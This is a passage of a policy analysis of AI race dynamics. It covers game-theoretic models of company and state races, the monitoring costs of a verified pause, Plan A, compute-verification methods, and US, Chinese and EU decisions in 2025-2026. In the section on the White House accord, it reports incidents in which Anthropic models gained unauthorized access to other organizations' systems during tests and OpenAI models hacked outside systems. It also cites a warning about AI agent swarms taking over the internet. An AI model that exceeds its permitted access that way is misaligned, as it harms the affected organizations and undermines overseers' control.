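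The 18 months and the 75% come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI's future. Both numbers are judgments about a scenario. The group offered them "for the sake of example", and Gan does not present them as estimates. Gan also reports results for a full-speed risk of 25%.

### Why rivals finish in 18 months instead of 69

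In the model of companies, three rivals each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize, and a company that arrives earlier has better odds of winning. A company one year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55% of the time.

Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a company will accept it. If a common rule slows all three equally, nobody loses ground, and the only cost of delay is that profits arrive later. With a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A company that decides alone needs a reduction of

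Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of companies, r is the discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is three times r because each company counts only a third of the hazard it creates. The second term is what a company gains by taking the prize from its rivals. With κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the two terms add up to about 8.3 percentage points, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

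| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They decide separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The race adds 69 percentage points of risk compared with the common rule. Ending the contest for the prize removes 63 of those points, or 91%. But if each company already counts all the hazard it creates, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The contest's share varies because its effect is multiplied by that of the uncounted hazard. A company that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including better odds of winning. Averaged over both orders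 of removing the two causes, the contest explains 65% of the gap. When the full-speed risk is 25%, its average share is 44%, and the uncounted hazard explains more than half.

The 18-month race is an input to the model, because Gan chose κ so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore cannot measure how strong the contest between real companies is. It does show that if the risk were 75%, impatience and the uncounted hazard alone would not produce such a fast race.

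The 69 months are a result, but they depend on the companies' payoffs, which leave out what customers lose by waiting and what everybody else loses in a catastrophe. The common rule is also less of a halt than it looks. By month 69, computing power has grown about 2,900-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than the companies' total at the start.

If companies expect compounding returns to make first place more valuable, π rises. Raising it from one half to three quarters makes the companies spend 95% of their computing power on research, the most the model allows, and they finish in 14.6 months with an 81% risk. Lowering π to one quarter lengthens the race to 29 months and cuts the risk to 49%.

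Faster compounding can also intensify the race when the prize stays the same. With κ fixed, companies use 33% of their computing power for research if a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, but 95% if it lasts 12. Gan holds the full-speed risk at 75% in both cases, so the shorter takeoff has more risk per month, and getting through each month faster avoids more of it.

### Restraint by one company, and audits without a speed limit

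If just one company adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves.

Gan finds that in a nearly even race among N companies, rivals slow down in response only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times as large as what each company has at stake apart from the prize. For three companies, the prize must be more than three times as large. For two, the threshold is zero, so the rival slows down whatever the size of the prize. When one of two companies slows down, the other has better than even odds of winning, so it gains less from extra speed and has more to lose in a catastrophe. This result gives some support to the hope that a state's restraint will lead its only rival to slow down, although Gan derived it for companies and for small changes.

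Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which commits six companies to safety controls and outside audits but does not limit their speed. If the audits led every company to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies would put the remaining 75% into capability research and finish in about 16 months instead of 18. The extra safety work would still lower the risk from 75% to 54%, but a common rule with the same safety work would lower it to 4%.

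The audits fail to slow the race because they don't change how much each company gains from speed. This assumes that the audits affect only the amount of safety research. An auditor with the power to block a training run or a release would also limit speed.

### Publishing every finding at once

Immediate publication can have the same effect as the common rule. If every company publishes each finding immediately, none can get ahead, so working faster does not improve a company's chance of winning. Each company's research advances the AI of all three, so each company bears all the hazard that its research adds, instead of a third. Extra effort by one company changes both the shared hazard and the end date of the takeoff by a third as much as the same effort by all three would. Each company therefore faces the same trade-off between hazard and delay as someone setting a common rule, and research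 falls to the 0.06% level.

Publication would be less effective in practice. If companies publish three months late, a company that makes a discovery can still get a three-month head start, which multiplies its odds against a rival by 1.25 in the model. Companies might also keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the companies publish.

### How long a leader can stop

A foreign rival puts the slow common rule out of reach for one country acting alone. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leading country that spent only 0.06% of its computing power on research would lose its lead in less than 14 months. The follower's progress each month is

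own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability),

where δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. Its own research compounds in the same way as the leader's.

A simplified case without compounding shows why catching up takes longer than the lead suggests. Suppose the leader is 30 points ahead, and the follower gains five points a month, one from its own research and four from copying. At that speed, the follower is six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows. When the gap is 15 points, copying adds only two points a month, and by the end it adds almost nothing. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would need if all five points came from its own research.

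The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, and infers from them that copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share directly.

A leader can therefore halt alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead. If it uses the time for safety research, the worldwide risk of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. A monthly ceiling on hazard lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% but raises the worldwide risk to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader mainly in the late stages, which lets the follower catch up when both countries' systems are most dangerous.

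The AI Futures Project considers a risk ceiling the best domestic policy because it slows the late stages, when extra time is most useful for safety work. The ceiling fails in Gan's simulation for almost the same reason, but the simulation keeps it fixed, whereas the AI Futures Project would relax it if China accelerated.

### When copying calms a race and when it does not

Spillovers seem to have opposite effects in the two papers. Publishing everything makes the race between companies less intense, while a leader that pauses has less time if a foreign follower copies its work.

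Full and immediate sharing differs from partial copying because nobody can get ahead, so there is no prize for being first. With partial copying, the leader still has an advantage to lose, and faster copying only lets the follower erase it sooner. In the example above, doubling the copying rate δ cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to eight, and halving δ raises it to 16. Gan's full model, in which the follower's own research speeds up, gives 14.9 months for the halved rate.

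A government could therefore reasonably protect its findings while its rival races, and share them once both have agreed to stop. But sharing leaves the countries more evenly matched, so a country that then hides a new finding immediately takes the lead. Full sharing removes the contest only as long as the countries can tell that none of them is hiding findings.

### What a verified pause requires

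Gan then lets both countries pause capability research while continuing safety research. Each country's payoff is:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 if it secretly resumes and the rival does not respond in time
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the rival advances

Monitoring uncovers a secret advance at a rate of m per month, so the chance of finding it within a response window of w months is 1 − exp(−mw). The other country then restarts and both race. Cheating does not pay if

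3.2 exp(−mw) + 1.0 [1 − exp(−mw)] ≤ 2.5,

which means that mw must be at least 0.383. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating.

Monitoring costs each country 27m. Since a country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, it will pay for an m of at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. An agreement is therefore possible only if

w ≥ 0.383/0.056 ≈ 6.9 months.

The leader's response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart, which the table assumes is zero. The window shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats. The countries' AI stays the same, but their computing power keeps growing, so a secret program that started later would catch up faster.

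| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring cost per country | Gain from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

After month 18.9, the cost exceeds the gain. Cheating can still be deterred, but neither country is willing to bear that cost. The next table shows how other assumptions change the date. Its last two rows apply Gan's formulas to different payoffs.

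| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.4 months | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 months | month 10.9 |
| Control of AI is worth twice as much | 8.9 months | about month 11 |
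| Survival is worth twice as much, whoever is in control | 4.3 months | about month 31 |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable than cheating. Gan sets the pause at 36 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until too little of the pause remains for a secret program to catch up.

A government that expects the leader's gains to compound values control of AI more. Doubling that value increases a country's gain from cheating more than its gain from the pause, so the agreement ends about eight months earlier. If the government expects AI to benefit both countries whoever leads, the agreement lasts about a year longer.

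Near-equal rivals have less time to respond. A follower that is still six months behind, but has as much computing power as the leader and does not depend on copying, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring, so no agreement can start unless monitoring becomes cheaper. If the countries are equally capable, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is not decisive. The agreement can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes a year of full-speed progress, but it can never start if six months are enough.

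These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The game sets the risk of catastrophe at 10% if both countries pause and 40% if both race, while the takeoff model puts these risks at about 2% and 80%. With the takeoff model's figures, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart it. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement is possible only from then until month 10.4.

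Deterrence also leaves a large risk, because a government that cheats anyway would succeed 68% of the time in the main example. Limiting that chance to 10% would cost each country 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from pausing.

On the other hand, the game may exaggerate what the follower gains by cheating, because it treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive. In the takeoff model, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake the leader, but then has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's. The leader still finishes first even if it waits the full 36 months before restarting.

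### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes an agreement of this kind in detail. The project calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and researchers publish their work. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, calls a joint regulatory regime its "linchpin". According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries.

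A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. But Gan assumes that computing power quadruples every year, while Plan A slows its growth to between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034. For equally capable rivals, Gan gives a formula for the last month in which an agreement is possible. If a secret program would need 12 months to gain a decisive lead at the start of the pause, that month is

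(1/γ) ln[(exp(12γ) − 1) / (exp(6.9γ) − 1)],

where γ is the monthly rate at which added computing power speeds up research. In Gan's example, γ is 5.8% and the agreement can last 12.4 months. With Plan A's growth rates, γ is between 1.0% and 2.9%, and the agreement can last between 22 and 60 months. At the slowest rate, it would just reach the end of the five years.

A secret program would probably no longer need 12 months, because computing power grows a great deal before the pause. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing power would be about 100 times as large by 2033 and 10,000 times as large by 2040, and compares the unused capacity to dry tinder. If ten times the computing power makes AI-driven research about five times as fast, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a takeoff that would have lasted a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a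 day in 2040.

Gan's assumption about diminishing returns is milder, but 10,000 times the computing power would still shorten the 18-month takeoff to about ten days. With so little time to respond, monitoring would have to cost less than a twentieth of what Gan assumes. Plan A also pauses near the end of Gan's takeoff, when AI has already made research much more productive, while Gan's countries pause at the beginning.

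Plan A addresses this by letting each side destroy the other's computing power. The United States would put its data centers in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the rival could reach them, and chips would stop working without regular permission from the other side. Forethought doubts that a government could detect a violation and destroy the data centers within days. It is even more concerned that the government would choose not to, because it would lose its own data centers in return. Gan's game has the same credibility problem, since a threat to restart deters nobody if restarting is worse than waiting.

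To avoid such hesitation, Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. False alarms would then be very dangerous. If monitoring has a 1% chance of producing a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one in five years is 45%. Gan's model leaves out false alarms.

Plan A also narrows the gap between the rivals. Forethought reports that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China before the deal, but less than twice as much by 2040. Publishing all research also removes most of the leader's advantage in algorithms. That should weaken the contest, as in Gan's model of publication. But the plan forbids companies to use published algorithms that regulators consider too dangerous, so a cheater could gain a lead just by using them.

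Forethought leans toward a different order, in which governments first stop building chips and let software improve slowly. In Gan's model, a paused leader's response window stops shrinking if computing power stops growing. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought also thinks AI that improves through more computing power is probably safer, because people can more easily follow its reasoning. Forethought would still limit chips first, because governments can build more later but would be very reluctant to destroy those they have.

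### What inspectors can check

Gan represents monitoring by a single number, the rate at which it detects cheating. In practice, inspectors would need to find the chips and then find out what the chips are being used for.

Large data centers are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images, along with other methods, to independently check what companies report. Images of a building cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

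In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose tracking chips, checking how their owners use them and limiting the computation in a training run. They believe these measures would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted them today, but warn that advances in AI could make them less effective. They also say the political will does not yet exist.

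To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors could install network taps, devices that record the data passing between machines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes collecting these records in one place and evaluating them in another, a facility with no outside connection. The records contain trade secrets and customers' data, so the inspecting country would at first receive only a digital fingerprint of each. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that the inspecting country could later demand a random selection of the originals. Comparing these with the fingerprints would show whether the other side had altered any. The facility would disclose only what both sides had agreed on.

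Random checks spare inspectors from examining every record. If 1% of a data center's records are false, 500 random checks have less than a 1% chance of missing them all. But the checks cover only computers that a country has declared. So a low detection rate in Gan's model could represent excellent monitoring of declared data centers and a poor chance of finding a secret one.

Scattered computers are a limited threat for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run spread across different places was only about 0.1% the scale of a leading model. It also cites Plan A's estimate that training one such model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

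Better algorithms could change this. In the discussion of AI 2040, one commenter expected open research to produce a method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict publication. Another replied that if the American and Chinese governments alone knew such a method, each could use it in secret. Counting chips would not detect either danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise.

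The equipment also needs more work. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya calls for demonstrations and pilot projects, and lists open questions about how to split optical signals without weakening them too much and how to make enough secure taps in time. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable approaches for some agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Harack argues that governments can make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk by investing in verification now.

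## 2025–December 2026: What governments decided, and the reasons they gave

Inspections are useful only if governments want limits on AI. In 2025 and 2026, the US government mostly declined to limit how fast companies could develop it, although it sometimes delayed a release. In the models, a government accepts more risk if it expects the leader's gains to compound, and much more if it also has a rival. One can compare each decision with that prediction by asking whether officials mentioned compounding or only rivalry, whether the decision accepted more risk, and whether lobbying, jobs or domestic politics would explain it equally well.

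This record cannot prove the prediction right or wrong, because nobody can observe a United States without a Chinese rival, and the reason an official gives in public may not be the real one. A president who dislikes regulation, for example, may cite China because that argument persuades people who would otherwise want rules. Decisions that went in opposite directions within a few days or weeks of each other are the most informative, because the rivalry with China hardly changed in between.

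### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. It argues mainly that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Such a lead could reinforce itself, because customers and developers often choose the technology that most others already use. This mechanism differs from AI speeding up AI research. The plan also predicts that AI will accelerate science, but presents this as a benefit in itself, not as a reason the leader would pull further ahead.

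If the country with the largest AI ecosystem wins the race, a country can win by spreading its technology. The plan encourages open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and calls for exporting American AI to allies. Davidson argued nearly the opposite, that a country could outgrow the rest only by keeping its technology from spreading. The plan also calls for stricter enforcement of export controls on chips. A rival would get some American models for free but fewer chips to run them on, so it is unclear how the plan would change the value of coming second.

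In January 2025, Trump had revoked Joe Biden's order on AI oversight. The plan went further by directing agencies to find and repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI, and to limit AI funding for states whose rules might make that funding less effective. It also called for a "try-first" culture in industries that are slow to adopt AI, such as health care. The government is accepting more risk with these steps if the rules would have prevented harm, but the White House did not estimate how much more.

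The plan also supports safety research. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text in a policy database, the White House wanted breakthroughs in understanding and controlling AI systems because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense. Safety research would therefore let the government use AI where lives are at stake. In the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, such research reduces the danger where states already use a technology, but can increase it where they have held back from using it.

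The administration gave other reasons for the plan. It promised high-paying jobs from building data centers, and it quoted Vice President JD Vance's argument that heavy regulation would unfairly benefit established companies. A government with these views might have removed the same rules even if it had no Chinese rival.

### RAND's exercises, October 2025

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a crisis exercise about an AI race, from a series called "Day After AGI". Participants met under a simulated National Security Advisor to recommend a course of action to the president. They first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted the government's support.

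Participants' recommendations depended on how much they thought being first would matter. Those who believed AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more likely. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety would give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

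The first section's formula predicts this pattern, in which a larger prize gap raises the tolerable risk and a worse disaster lowers it. The added risk here was mainly a confrontation between two nuclear powers, which most of the models leave out.

The exercises are the most direct evidence that believing a lead would last correlates with willingness to take risks, but they do not show that one causes the other. A person who already distrusts China may be more inclined both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to favor a hard line. To test whether the belief affects risk-taking, RAND could randomly brief some groups that a lead would last and others that China would soon catch up. It would also need to run the exercise without a Chinese program to learn how much participants hurry when they have no rival. RAND's summary does not identify the participants or report how many favored each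 option.

Some of the participants' recommendations did not require anyone to be less careful. Participants often favored investing in AI companies and loosening energy regulations, and also discussed giving the companies access to classified data. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources can make a race either safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms compete.

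Participants had to recommend a response before anyone could tell them whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. They also wanted the government to be able to find this out quickly.

### The order that Trump postponed and then signed

In May 2026, the White House drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Under the draft, AI companies could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before releasing them to other partners. Trump postponed the May 21 signing hours before it was due to begin, after the White House had invited technology executives to attend.

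Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). He also mentioned jobs, according to a fuller version of his remarks in Mitchell (2026), *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*. He gave no reason why the lead would grow. One person familiar with the decision told Axios that Trump delayed the executive order mainly because he "just hates regulation".

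Several technology leaders had also objected. The news site Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and the investor and Trump adviser David Sacks persuaded the White House to call off the signing. Musk publicly disputed that he had pressured the administration, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Semafor also reported that OpenAI supported the order.

Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2, 12 days later. The new version shortened the period of government access from 90 days to 30 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*). The rivalry with China can hardly have changed in 12 days, so it cannot by itself explain why Trump rejected one order and signed the other. The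 shorter period may have answered some of the objections. Trump also faced political pressure to act, because much of his own movement favored AI regulation (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

Faster progress can explain why companies resist even a short delay. The next table assumes that the United States leads by six months and uses METR's older and newer estimates of how long it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double.

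| Length of the review | Share of the six-month lead | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% | 5% | 9% |
| 30 days | 16% | 10% | 21% |
| 90 days | 49% | 34% | 77% |

At the faster pace, a model that waits 90 days falls much further behind the best that developers could build by then. But the review would reduce the country's lead by far less than the table suggests, because the company can work on its next model in the meantime. Chinese developers also cannot yet train their own models on the outputs of the one under review, so a delay might even slow them down. The delay mainly hurts the company, which loses sales, and customers, who have to wait.

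Trump's argument about the lead also conflicts with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a larger lead allows the winner to be safer. By Mitchell's account, Trump called the American lead "very substantial", which in that model would be a reason to take more care. Semafor called the same lead "tenuous", and a narrow lead would give a racing government a stronger reason to hurry.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, attributes American leadership to a talented industry and light regulation. It mentions "global AI dominance" but not compounding returns. The order covers models that the director of the National Security Agency decides are capable enough at hacking. Companies can choose whether to give the government access to these models, and the order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory license.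 This voluntary review still adds a little caution compared with no review.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed this order, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement through export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Because the ban covered some of Anthropic's own employees, the company suspended access for everyone.

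The government said it feared that hostile actors could get around the models' safeguards. In late June, it let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision followed an evaluation of the risk that the models might reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating weaknesses in safeguards.

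This decision reduced risk for a time and cost a leading American company sales. Rivalry can explain the decision, even though it may seem to contradict the idea that governments in a race become less careful. In most of the models, the state that deploys a system gets its benefits. But a commercial system that anyone can use may also help an adversary attack the state where it was built. A government that fears such attacks has a reason to slow the release of AI while still developing it quickly.

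The administration's quarrel with Anthropic is another possible explanation. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had called the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Amodei had also resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. The quarrel is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. That analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

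### Replies to the call for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. He warned that within six to 12 months, AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, and Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement.

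Trump rejected it within days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters. In the models, this means that second place is worth nothing, which greatly raises the risk a state will tolerate. Trump did not say why the winner would stay ahead, so his remark could reflect a belief in compounding returns, a belief in military superiority, or a wish to be first.

Trump also denied that there was much danger. He called the warnings "a hoax" and said of robots taking over the world, "That's not going to happen." In the models, a government knows the risk and accepts it because the prize is large enough. A government that thinks the risk is close to zero can race without believing it is taking on any added risk, so its decision does not show how much risk it would tolerate. Wanting to win may also make a government less willing to believe warnings, but in the models the estimate of the risk does not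 depend on the size of the prize.

Sacks objected for other reasons. He accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals. He argued that if Anthropic found its unreleased models frightening, it could slow down without "anyone else's permission", and had a selfish reason to, since it could be liable for a damaging cyberattack. Here Sacks treats the risk as falling mostly on Anthropic. If others share the risk and rivals keep racing, one company's restraint reduces it much less than a common rule would, as in Gan's model.

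The suspicion that the proposal served Anthropic had some basis. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A slowdown that affected everyone equally would have helped it stay ahead. But Anthropic's self-interest does not explain why Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, also welcomed the proposal.

Congress did not act either. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety. He acknowledged a need for safeguards but called the loss of the American edge over China a "national security threat", according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The midterm elections were less than seven weeks away, and public opinion was turning against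 AI and data centers. This pushed politicians toward regulation, so public opinion cannot explain their reluctance, but campaign donors, economic hopes or divisions between the parties might.

Beijing did not welcome the proposal. Chen cites a Reuters report that Amodei wanted democratic countries to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. Asked about the proposal, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development. Chinese state media described the proposal as a strategy of containment, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026).

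A calculation with invented numbers shows why a follower might refuse such an offer. Suppose that a slowdown removes all risk of disaster but guarantees that the United States comes first, while a race gives China a 30% chance of winning. First place is worth 100, and a disaster is worth −100 to each side. If second place is worth nothing, China is better off racing unless the race carries more than a 23% risk of disaster. If second place is worth 80, that threshold falls to 3.2%. A leader that insists on keeping its lead would therefore have to offer the follower a lot in return, such as access to the benefits of AI.

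### The accord and its deadlines

On September 29, two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) also notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

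The accord relies on AI companies to police themselves, though it followed a series of safety failures at such companies. In September, for example, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

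Tan's model predicts that a limited AI disaster will not slow a race unless governments change what the racers gain or lose. These incidents were far smaller than the disaster Tan describes, but the response was similar, with companies accepting more checks but no limit on their speed. In Gan's model, audits that lead to more safety work reduce the risk of catastrophe without slowing the race.

The accord probably reduced the risk that the government accepted, but only slightly. Any further reduction depends on how the companies carry it out and whether Congress follows with laws, which the text leaves open. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

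Trump also said that day that AI would eclipse the Industrial Revolution and he would not "stifle" it. The Council of Economic Advisers had made the same comparison in January. The comparison implies enormous gains from AI, but not necessarily a larger gap between the prizes for winning and losing the race. The companies had more immediate reasons to avoid strict limits. Anthropic was planning to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion, although its leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, while Altman delayed its share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

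In the autumn, Trump softened his language and came to accept that AI posed some danger, but rivalry with China continued to limit what he would do about it. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

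In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. He argues that the odds depend on how developers train, test and protect their systems, and he proposes principles for legislation. The race models also treat the risk as dependent on what developers do.

On December 3, the White House said the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These dates make the agreement easier to check, but each company can still decide how fast to develop its next model.

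### China and the European Union

Chinese officials and commentators rejected the idea that AI is a single race that one country wins. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the Global Times that Washington feared China would catch up faster if the United States slowed down. He thought this fear could push safety and long-term risks aside, and that a winner-takes-all approach could make common rules harder to build. Chen also quotes a technology analyst who says that China is developing and regulating AI at the same time.

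These statements are weak evidence of how China weighs the risk. The Global Times is a state newspaper, and a country in second place has good reason to argue against rules that would preserve the leader's advantage. None of the people it quotes says how much China should slow down, or whether Beijing expects AI to improve itself.

The behavior of Chinese companies is better evidence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that they are pursuing different kinds of progress from their American rivals, because of both constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities. If Beijing cares more about using AI throughout its economy than about reaching a particular capability first, second place is worth more to it, and it has less reason to take risks to win. RAND's exercise assumed the opposite, a China that stakes $200 billion on reaching AGI within a year. An American government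 that wrongly expects such a program might cut corners to beat it.

The American plan of July 2025 also described slow adoption as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI, so the contrast between the countries is easy to exaggerate. The constraints on China's industry may be temporary. A company that competes on cheap or widely used models because it lacks chips may try to build the most capable models once it can get enough chips.

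Hsiao reports that European governments responded to Amodei's call by saying that halting AI was not an option. The European Union had already postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, through an amendment that took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. It also wanted to reduce the burden on business.

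By postponing these duties, Europe accepts more risk for longer, but the risk differs from that of a race to superintelligence. The duties cover particular uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices, where a failure mainly harms the people directly involved. Late standards would have been a problem even if Europe had no competitors, and Europe could want its companies to be more competitive without believing that the leader's gains compound.
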